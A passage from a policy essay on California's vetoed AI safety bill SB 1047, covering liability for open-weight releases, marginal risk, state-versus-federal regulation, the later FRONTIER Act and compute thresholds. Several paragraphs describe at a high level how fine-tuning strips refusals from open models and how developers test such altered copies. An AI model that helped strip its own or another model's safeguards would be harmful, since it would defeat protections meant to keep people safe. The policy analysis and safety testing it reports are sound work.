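The stranger has committed serious crimes and owes the victims damages, but probably can't pay them. SB 1047 adds no liability for the stranger, because someone who spends $1 million on fine-tuning is not a developer under the bill. The website that hosted the weights has no duties under the bill either. If the stranger rented computing power, the supplier didn't have to check their identity, because the bill requires those checks only for customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. The company that released the weights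 is therefore the only business the Attorney General can sue.

Lofgren wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. Lessig replied that misuse alone created no liability, and the bill's text supports him. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties, most likely by failing to take reasonable care, and that its model caused or materially enabled the attack.

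To defend itself on the first point, the company would need records of tests on altered copies of the model. Its staff should have altered the model as a stranger might, by removing its refusals, training it on hacking problems and connecting it to tools, and then measured what it could do. The company would also have to show how it responded to the results. It might have removed dangerous material from the training data, or delayed the release while utilities repaired their systems.

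On the second point, Calvin said of an almost identical case that the developer would not have materially enabled the harm if its model didn't help the attacker, who could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. But a stranger with $1 million can't train a $150 million model, so the company would have to show that another available model would have served the attacker about as well, or that the help its own model gave made no difference. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges will ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

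| Before the release | Is the company exposed? |
|---|---|
| It tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests | Probably, if its model made the difference |
| It attacked its own model thoroughly and found nothing; the stranger used a method nobody knew | Probably not |
| It found that altered copies could plan such an attack, and released the weights anyway | Very probably |
| It found the same thing, but people could already download an equally helpful model | Probably not |

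The third row describes the case in which the bill would have stopped a release. A company that knows its safeguards can be removed in an afternoon can't rely on them to make the release reasonable, and Brookings acknowledged that a jury could decide the company should have withheld the weights. The California Legislature's final text banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so Lessig overstated his case when he wrote that nothing in SB 1047 would restrict access to models. Bengio acknowledged that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

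### Why a careful company might still have held back

Opponents feared that the bill would also stop safe releases. Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which are used in blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. If motor makers were liable for every bomb that used their motors, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. The comparison fits strict liability better than a rule of reasonable care, and Ng was criticizing an earlier draft with a broader test of "hazardous capability". But like a motor maker, a model developer can't choose its users after the sale.

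Mozilla (2024), in a joint letter with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, similarly argued that no developer of a word processor could give an assurance that nobody would use it to type a ransom note. The three organisations supported CalCompute and said they wanted effective regulation, but they thought some of the outcomes the bill required developers to certify were "difficult if not impossible" to certify responsibly. A week later, Wiener removed the standard of reasonable assurance they had objected to.

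In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng worried that a company might release a model with safeguards that everyone considered sensible, and that a prosecutor might persuade a jury years later, after opinion had shifted, that they were unreasonable. The amendments did not remove this worry. Dean Ball feared in *Hyperdimensional* that the result would amount to strict liability, above all for open models. He also noted that, for an open model, the yearly statement to the Attorney General would be a signed admission that strangers could remove the safeguards, which the state could later use against the company.

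Ball and Understanding AI both doubted that the law would let developers weigh a safeguard against the loss of usefulness it caused. Understanding AI gave the example that people can make a truck into a bomb by filling it with fertiliser and diesel. Truck makers could never certify that this won't happen, yet nobody wants to ban trucks. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care always involves balancing benefits and drawbacks. He is right about negligence law, but a company would not know how a jury would balance them until it had already released the weights.

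Even a small risk of a mistaken verdict is more likely to deter a company from giving a model away than from selling access to it. Suppose releasing the weights is worth $20 million to the company, mostly because outsiders improve its software for free, and $300 million to others. If the company sees a 5 per cent chance of wrongly losing a $600 million case, its expected cost is $30 million. That exceeds its $20 million gain, so it doesn't release the weights, and the $320 million in total benefits is lost. A company that expected to earn $1 billion by selling access to the same model would do so despite the risk.

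Opponents expected that if releases stopped, start-ups would have fewer models to build on, and the AI Alliance expected start-ups to rely more on proprietary systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience at Y Combinator that open models had "tremendous potential" to promote competition. Opponents also expected outside researchers to find it harder to check a company's claims. Mozilla and its co-signers pointed out that open models are easier for academics, campaigners and regulators to test.

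Li's "death knell" was still an exaggeration. The bill would not have withdrawn Llama 3.1 or any smaller model, so her students could have kept studying them. *Understanding AI* more plausibly predicted a market in which the strongest models would be closed and open models would be much weaker. Academics would then have had to study AI without the weights of the most important models.

### Marginal risk

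Whether that loss would have been justified depends on what the withheld models would have done. The usual test is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps.

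For the attack on the grid, an analyst would first describe the attacker, here a person with $1 million and some skill. The analyst would then estimate how often such people succeed without open models and how well utilities already defend themselves. The next steps are to find evidence of how much the new model would help the attacker, consider how hard it would be to defend against that extra help, and state the assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

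Suppose such an attack would cost $10 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. If the release raises the chance to 2.1 per cent, it adds an expected $10 million of harm a year, and a law that deters it throws away $320 million of benefits to prevent very little. If the release raises the chance to 6 per cent, it adds $400 million a year, and deterring it is the purpose of the law. The wording of the bill is identical in both cases. (All these numbers are invented.)

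Nobody could quantify the marginal risk of releasing model weights in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to characterise it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, came to a similar view. NTIA (2024) found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were appropriate at the time, or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting the weights of "currently available systems".

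Lofgren cited both works to Wiener as evidence that the danger of open release did not justify the bill's precautions. But both had found that the evidence was missing, not that the danger was small. NTIA's advice also concerned the models of July 2024, whereas the bill covered larger ones. NTIA did argue, with good reason, that prohibiting releases would prevent researchers from gathering the missing evidence. SB 1047 might have hindered that research by keeping some models from researchers, but it would also have added evidence by making developers test altered copies and record how they did it.

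The bill had its own marginal-risk test, which excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but "elsewhere" did not include other covered models. If a rival had already published a covered model that gave the same instructions, the San Francisco company could not have used this exclusion and would have had to argue about causation instead. If the instructions were available from a model below the $100 million threshold, the exclusion might have protected it.

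### Open models since the veto

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. By its own figures, DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on computing for the final training run of the model underneath R1, so SB 1047 would not have applied. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by the end of that year, according to Gomes, who argues that restrictions mostly push people towards suppliers whom nobody monitors. Gomes doesn't measure the marginal risk of any model, and some of the evidence concerns smuggled chips. Still, each new model adds less risk when people can already download many good ones.

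Safeguards remain easy to remove. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples could remove them within minutes. Filtering the training data looks more promising. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the same institute reported that small models trained without texts about biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, although the models could still use such information if it was in the prompt. EleutherAI had co-signed Mozilla's letter a year earlier. If the bill had been in force, a court could have asked why a developer had not filtered its data this way.

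OpenAI also showed that a company can test what a hostile fine-tuner might achieve. Before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do. OpenAI gave these results as one reason for releasing the models. The San Francisco company would have needed much the same test in its defence.

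However, comparing each release only with the last one can miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten companies each publish a model that raises the yearly chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. Each release adds $10 million of expected harm, which looks small beside its benefits, but together they raise the chance from 2 to 3 per cent. Models have also become far better at hacking since NTIA wrote its report, so the first company to publish the weights of a new leading model could add much more than 0.1 points.

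### Was the quarrel over open weights about design?

Part of the dispute over open weights was about drafting. The objection to the kill switch concerned a few missing words, which Wiener added, and the fine-tuning threshold changed several times for similar reasons. The AI Alliance still called for a veto after these amendments, saying that the concerns it had raised in May "remain". Redrafting could not have satisfied everyone about the duty of care for derivatives, because one of the bill's main purposes was to discourage the release of dangerous models.

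Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped companies from releasing their models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Ball wrote that AI might one day become too dangerous to release openly, and that in such a world the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He opposed the bill because he didn't believe he lived in that world, and he promised to update his views if new evidence appeared.

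Even Ball's view did not rest only on risk, since he also thought that broad waivers of liability had made open-source software successful. Jeremy Howard, if Calvin described his view correctly, would have asked how the same models help defenders. A model that finds flaws in a power grid's software can help the utility repair them before an attacker finds them. For someone who expects defenders to gain more than attackers, an open model's greater capability is a reason to release it sooner.

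## Should a state regulate catastrophic AI risk at all?

Most of the objections so far would apply equally to a federal law, which could also contain a vague duty of care or discourage Meta from publishing a model. But some opponents objected to a state regulating these risks. They argued that a state lacks the knowledge to judge weapons risks, that fifty different state laws would be unworkable, and that the Constitution forbids a state to burden the national market so heavily. Someone could accept all of these arguments and still think that AI might kill millions of people.

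### Weapons and expertise

In August 2024, OpenAI wanted to leave weapons risks to federal experts at the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department, which had just set up the US AI Safety Institute. The company warned that states would weaken the federal effort if they hired from the same small pool of specialists. It also thought that decisions about open and closed models affected export controls and investment rules, and that federal authorities were best placed to manage these. It was willing to leave hiring bias, deepfakes, data centres and power plants to the states.

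Suppose the San Francisco company finds that its model can fill a gap in a published recipe for a nerve agent. Whether the gap matters may depend on classified information that California's Attorney General can't see. A federal laboratory could find out whether it matters, but a state court would have to rely on expert witnesses who disagree.

But SB 1047 left the testing to companies. OpenAI's warning about scarce talent is a good argument against setting up a state weapons laboratory, which the bill didn't propose. Anthropic pointed out that California could use whatever guidance the AI Safety Institute produced. States already regulate some dangerous things this way. California, for example, has licensed many users of radioactive material since 1962 under an agreement with the federal government.

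OpenAI also cited federal work, including President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills in Congress: one to back the AI Safety Institute, one to give researchers access to computing, and one to pay for AI education. None of the bills would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026, the House Science Committee was still working on the research and education bills (Lofgren, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*).

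### A patchwork of state laws

Companies usually train one model for the whole country, so differences between state laws can be expensive. The expense depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose one state's law costs a company $2 million. If the other 49 states copy it and each adds $100,000 of paperwork, the company pays $6.9 million. If each state instead demands its own $1 million set of tests, it pays $51 million. (These numbers are invented.)

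A company can often comply with different state laws by following the strictest one everywhere. If one state requires it to report a stolen model within 72 hours and another within 15 days, it can report to both within 72 hours. This doesn't work when one state forbids what another requires. In the 1950s, Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in 1959.

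When OpenAI complained of a patchwork of state laws, no other state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. OpenAI was worried that other states might follow California, and New York and Illinois later did.

If AI companies obey the strictest state's law everywhere, that state also governs the others. Texans would live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out, although the rules would protect them too. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a federal AI bill in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which they argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". That is a good reason to prefer a national law to a Californian one but a poor reason to prefer no law, because people in Ohio are better off if a Californian rule prevents an attack on their power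 grid.

### Was the bill unconstitutional?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct this trade even when Congress has not acted, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption, but in 2024 there was no federal statute on frontier AI safety that could preempt SB 1047, so Andreessen Horowitz invoked the dormant Commerce Clause instead.

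Courts nearly always reject a state law that favours local businesses over outsiders. SB 1047 didn't do this, and Californian companies would have borne much of its cost. Courts uphold an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). An Arizona grower was sending its high-quality cantaloupes to a packing shed 31 miles away in California, and Arizona ordered it to pack them in the state so that buyers would know where they came from. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, which would have had to build a new shed for about $200,000.

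Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already made it a crime to build a bioweapon or launch a large cyberattack. The firm added that a majority of the Supreme Court had reaffirmed the *Pike* test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

The firm was right about the majority, but California won that case. The state's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs confined in spaces too small to turn around in. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so the ban affected farmers in places such as Iowa. All nine justices refused to strike down a state law merely because it had large effects in other states. They disagreed about how to apply *Pike*.

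| Justices | Could a court weigh the burden against the benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No, because judges can't compare money with animal welfare | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No, for the same reason, although the burden was substantial | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes, but the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes, and the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden | Let the case continue |

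Six justices would therefore have been willing to apply *Pike* to SB 1047. The firm would still have had to prove that the law placed a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and that the burden clearly exceeded the benefits. SB 1047 would have had some benefit, because a law that punishes terrorists doesn't make a developer check whether its model would help them. To weigh the burden against the benefits, a judge would also have had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would probably have refused to do.

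Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill never mentioned doing business in California was stronger, since the pork ban applied only to sales in the state. That argument might have protected a company in Austin that trained a model for Texans alone, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which are all based in California. The firm also weakened its case by arguing that developers could escape the bill by leaving the state, because a bill that is easier to escape burdens commerce elsewhere less. Most of the bill would probably have survived a challenge, though perhaps after years in court.

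### Two usual defenders of California's laws

On 19 August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo reminded the Speaker of the Assembly that they had "acted vigorously" to protect some Californian laws from preemption, naming the state's privacy laws and its special powers under the federal Clean Air Act. But they thought the state should defer to Congress on the subjects SB 1047 covered. They argued that AI had an international reach and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. They also feared that the United States would lose its lead over China, and said Congress was already working on rules that would promote innovation as well as safety.

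This distinction might rest on the principle that states deal with harm to their own residents and leave national security to the federal government. Smog in Los Angeles mostly hurts people who live there, while an engineered pandemic would spread beyond California. But since 2009 California has also used its Clean Air Act powers to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and those gases warm the whole planet. The Clean Air Act differs from the other cases because Congress itself lets California set stricter standards for cars, with federal approval.

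Or the principle might be that a state should give way once Congress is at work on a subject, though Eshoo hadn't followed it on privacy. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) reports that she was one of only two members of a House committee to vote against a federal privacy bill that would have overridden California's law. She wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Yet she asked California to wait on AI catastrophes when Congress had no comparable bill ready.

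Lofgren and Eshoo's opinion of each law explains their position better than federalism does. They liked California's privacy laws, but they thought SB 1047 would do harm and lacked good evidence. They even welcomed its whistleblower protections and its new public reporting requirements for frontier systems, which would have been odd if they believed the whole subject belonged to Congress. It is reasonable to defend good state laws and oppose bad ones, but if that was their position, federalism adds little to their other objections.

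### Would Congress act in time?

Wiener replied to Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since people shared data on floppy disks. He exaggerated slightly, because a 2018 law made websites liable for promoting sex trafficking. But Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law or to protect net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

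California had regulated technology that crosses state lines before. It passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, as state privacy regulators noted in a letter published by the California Attorney General's office (2025). Every other state eventually passed one too, and companies have operated under these differing laws for years. Wiener himself wrote the state's net neutrality law in 2018, after federal regulators had abandoned their own rules. The Trump administration sued within hours, but the federal government dropped the suit after Biden took office. In 2022 a federal appeals court let California enforce the law, because regulators who had given up their own authority couldn't stop the state from using its power. The internet crosses state lines at least as easily as AI does, so the law is a good precedent for a state acting alone. It is weaker evidence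 that a state is competent to regulate AI risk, since checking whether an internet provider is slowing traffic doesn't require classified information.

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator, but feared that Congress would not act in time. It thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Newsom, too, later said in his veto message that a California-only approach may well be warranted.

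Both companies took weapons risks seriously and praised the federal AI Safety Institute, but they disagreed about whether to wait for Congress. People who agree about the risk can disagree about a state law simply because they expect Congress to act at different times. Suppose two people both think there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage. They agree that a sensible law, state or federal, would avert a tenth of this risk, which is worth $100 million a year, and that a state law would cost $200 million to introduce and later replace. The first person expects Congress to act in a year, so she thinks the state law would save only $100 million and isn't worth having. The second expects Congress to take five years, so he thinks it would save $500 million, well over its cost.

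Events have supported the second person's view. After the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that Congress and the administration were "both moving" on AI. By early December 2026, 27 months after Anthropic's letter, Congress still hadn't passed a law requiring developers to guard against catastrophe.

### Blocking state laws without replacing them

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both. The proposal would have spared it duplicate work and made use of federal expertise, but it would also have let companies satisfy a binding state law through a voluntary federal agreement.

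Republicans in Congress wanted to go much further. Their 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate removed this moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In the autumn, its supporters tried to attach a new version to the annual defence bill, but it was not in the final bill, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

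In a letter published by Rep. Doris Matsui's office (2025), about 80 House Democrats opposed this second attempt. They included Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had all opposed SB 1047. The signers called states "laboratories of democracy" and praised SB 53 as a "common-sense framework". Pelosi, Khanna and Bera may have lost patience with Congress, or trusted Trump less than Biden. But by November 2025 they clearly didn't think that states should stay out of frontier AI altogether, which suggests that their objections to SB 1047 were largely about its contents.

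Trump wanted "one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A president can't repeal state laws, so on 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), to pressure states in other ways. It told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce, as Andreessen Horowitz had argued about SB 1047. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones.

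The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. The order's goal was a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and it placed no duty on developers to prevent catastrophes.

On the day Trump signed the order, Lofgren called it "not lawful" in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). She told him to work with Congress on a federal standard instead. This was consistent with her 2024 position that California should defer to Congress, not to the president.

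### Federal rules on offer

In 2026, people who had asked for federal rules had specific proposals to support. The White House released a draft framework in March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. After seven weeks of criticism, they introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier safety rules as the FRONTIER Act.

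| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal safety duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Lawsuits and loss of federal money | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Preemption of some laws for three years | A safety framework for frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Preemption of frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Published safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |

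The FRONTIER Act resembles SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The largest would also need a government-licensed outside organisation to keep checking whether their precautions were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for 90 days, and renew the order after a new finding.

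This is stricter than SB 1047 for the largest companies and more lenient for smaller ones. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, which would exceed SB 1047's $15 million maximum for the San Francisco company in a little over two weeks. But a developer counts as "large" only if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. If the company had spent only a few hundred million dollars, it would have to publish a report on its model and disclose serious incidents, but it wouldn't need an auditor.

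In exchange, states could no longer impose their own rules on these subjects. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

Several people who had fought over SB 1047 supported the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as a sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had signed a letter to Newsom against SB 1047. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, calling the new bill "very much a step in the right direction" while noting that important issues remained. Trahan had signed the letter against preemption eight months earlier. That was consistent with backing the bill, because the letter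 objected to blocking state regulation while no meaningful federal protection existed.

Preemption still divided people who shared a concern about catastrophe. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the June draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. After Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and strengthened the audits, he called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, also praised it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The government would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and officials often miss such deadlines.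 If state laws lapsed immediately, developers might have no detailed rules to follow for months.

OpenAI's position had changed considerably by then. In July 2026 its chief global affairs officer welcomed the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as steps towards a national standard, a process he called "reverse federalism", in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). In September the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules and backed four Californian bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One bill would require AI models to meet federal screening standards against biological threats. In 2024 OpenAI had said that states should leave such threats to federal agencies, but it now supported the arrangement Anthropic had suggested, in which federal experts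 would set the standard and California would enforce it.

The company's critics see less change. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz back political groups that spend heavily to get a national framework that would override state rules. On Stan's reading, the company consistently wants to help write the rules, whichever government adopts them. But a president's donations aren't company policy, and a firm that only wanted weak rules would have had little reason to ask for mandatory ones or support bills on independent safety assessments. OpenAI's old objection to a patchwork of state laws had also lost some force, because the states were now copying each other.

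The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September 2026. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) says the Congress that meets in January 2027 has more appetite for regulating AI, but that the president, who prefers light regulation, may veto its bills. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

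## What reasons did the governor give for the veto, and do they hold?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the main arguments against the bill. He disagreed with anyone who thought that there was "no problem here to solve" or that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, which OpenAI had wanted the federal government to handle. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he wanted safety protocols, guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors.

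The governor objected to the bill's design. He said it selected models by their size and cost, didn't account for where people deployed them, and wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't mention liability, open weights, audits or companies leaving the state. He named the Board of Frontier Models without criticising it, and raised only a general concern about curtailing innovation.

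Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true, because a badly aimed law can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

### Why count operations?

SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, so a company had to be able to tell in advance whether the law applied. It couldn't have used the model's dangerous capabilities for this, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But it can estimate the number of operations from its plans. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about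 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

An outsider can make a rough check from the number of chips and how long they ran.

The number of operations is also a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capability. And a high threshold exempts most start-ups without an official having to examine them.

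Newsom replied that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". This could happen in several ways. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers. Reasoning models such as o1-preview do better when they spend longer on a problem, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation. Models trained on genetic sequences may help someone design a pathogen, even though they need far less computing than a chatbot.

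Lawmakers can deal with the last case by adding a second threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it lowered the threshold to 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California could have done the same, though it would also have had to waive the $100 million training-cost minimum for such models.

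Newsom also feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". That would be a reason for a veto only if the complacency did more harm than the law did good. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent, with 1.5 percentage points from large models and 0.5 from small ones, and that the law removes a tenth of the danger from large models. The law then lowers the total by 0.15 points, and complacency would have to make small models 30 per cent more dangerous to cancel that out. If the two shares are reversed, the law removes only 0.05 points, and a rise of about 3 per cent in the danger from small models would cancel it out. Newsom gave no evidence of complacency, but his argument is stronger the weaker the link between a model's size and its danger.

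### Anthropic's figures

By that measure, the governor's argument has improved since 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less". In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and guessed that they had.

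SB 1047 would not have covered models trained with fewer computing operations than its threshold. Officials could not have brought them in by lowering that threshold, because at 2024 prices or lower these models would also have fallen below the bill's fixed $100 million cost threshold. Newsom wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself", and the bill could not do so on this point because of the cost threshold, which Wiener had added by amendment to reassure start-ups.

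If the threshold is too high to cover some capable models, the legislature can lower it, so this problem doesn't show that California was better off with no law. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had regarded 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and had urged a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains its models more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

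David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected that a lower threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said that threshold was about a hundredth of what leading models use. If Sacks and Kaplan are both right, models near the frontier can differ tenfold or more in training computation, so the number of operations is a rough guide to capability.

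Forecasts give Sacks some support. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators with a fixed threshold would have to handle many models or keep raising it. But better training methods are a reason to keep lowering it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. After about 15 months, matching it would take fewer operations than Anthropic's lower threshold of 10^25 (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

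Other triggers also have problems. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which a law could use, but a company would learn its model's score only after training it. Kaplan's post is mostly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this loss. As Kaplan noted, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

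Newsom presented a choice between regulating models by their cost and computing power or evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 combined the two approaches. It used cost and computing power to decide which developers had to assess risk, and they could still sell a large model that turned out to be harmless. A rough threshold does less damage if it only decides who has to run tests. Newsom was right that dangerous models could fall below the threshold, but wrong to imply that the bill used size in place of a risk assessment.

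### Models or uses?

Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It held "even the most basic functions" to stringent standards if a large model performed them. The Wall Street Journal illustrated the point with small models that help run electrical grids and large ones that answer customers' questions.

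For many harms, it is right to judge a model by its use rather than its size. A small model that misreads a medical scan can kill a patient, so it is more dangerous than a large one that misquotes an airline's baggage allowance. The harms in SB 1047 are different, as four cases show. The $150 million model in these cases is the one from the earlier examples.

| System | SB 1047 | A law on high-risk deployments |
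|---|---|---|
| A $2 million model that helps balance a power grid | Not covered | Covers the grid operator |
| The $150 million model, answering an airline's customers | Covered | Probably not covered |
| The same model, helping a gang plan an attack on the grid | Covered | Covers the gang, which ignores it |
| The same model, still in testing at the company | Covered | Not covered |

The last three rows involve the same weights. When the company releases a general-purpose model, it can't list everything people will do with it, and the gang won't register as a high-risk user. Mowshowitz made this argument in his commentary on the veto, where he called the ability to cause a catastrophe a property of the model and argued that people will use a capable model for whatever it can do, especially if its weights are open.

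Timothy Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, took the other side and cited the slogan that safety is "not a model property". The slogan is partly right, because the same explanation of how a substation works can help an engineer repair it or a saboteur wreck it, and the model often can't tell which of them is asking. But the developer still decides what the model refuses, which accounts to close and whether to publish the weights. Laws on misuse don't govern those decisions, so they are a poor substitute for duties on developers. The European Union has both rules for high-risk uses and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

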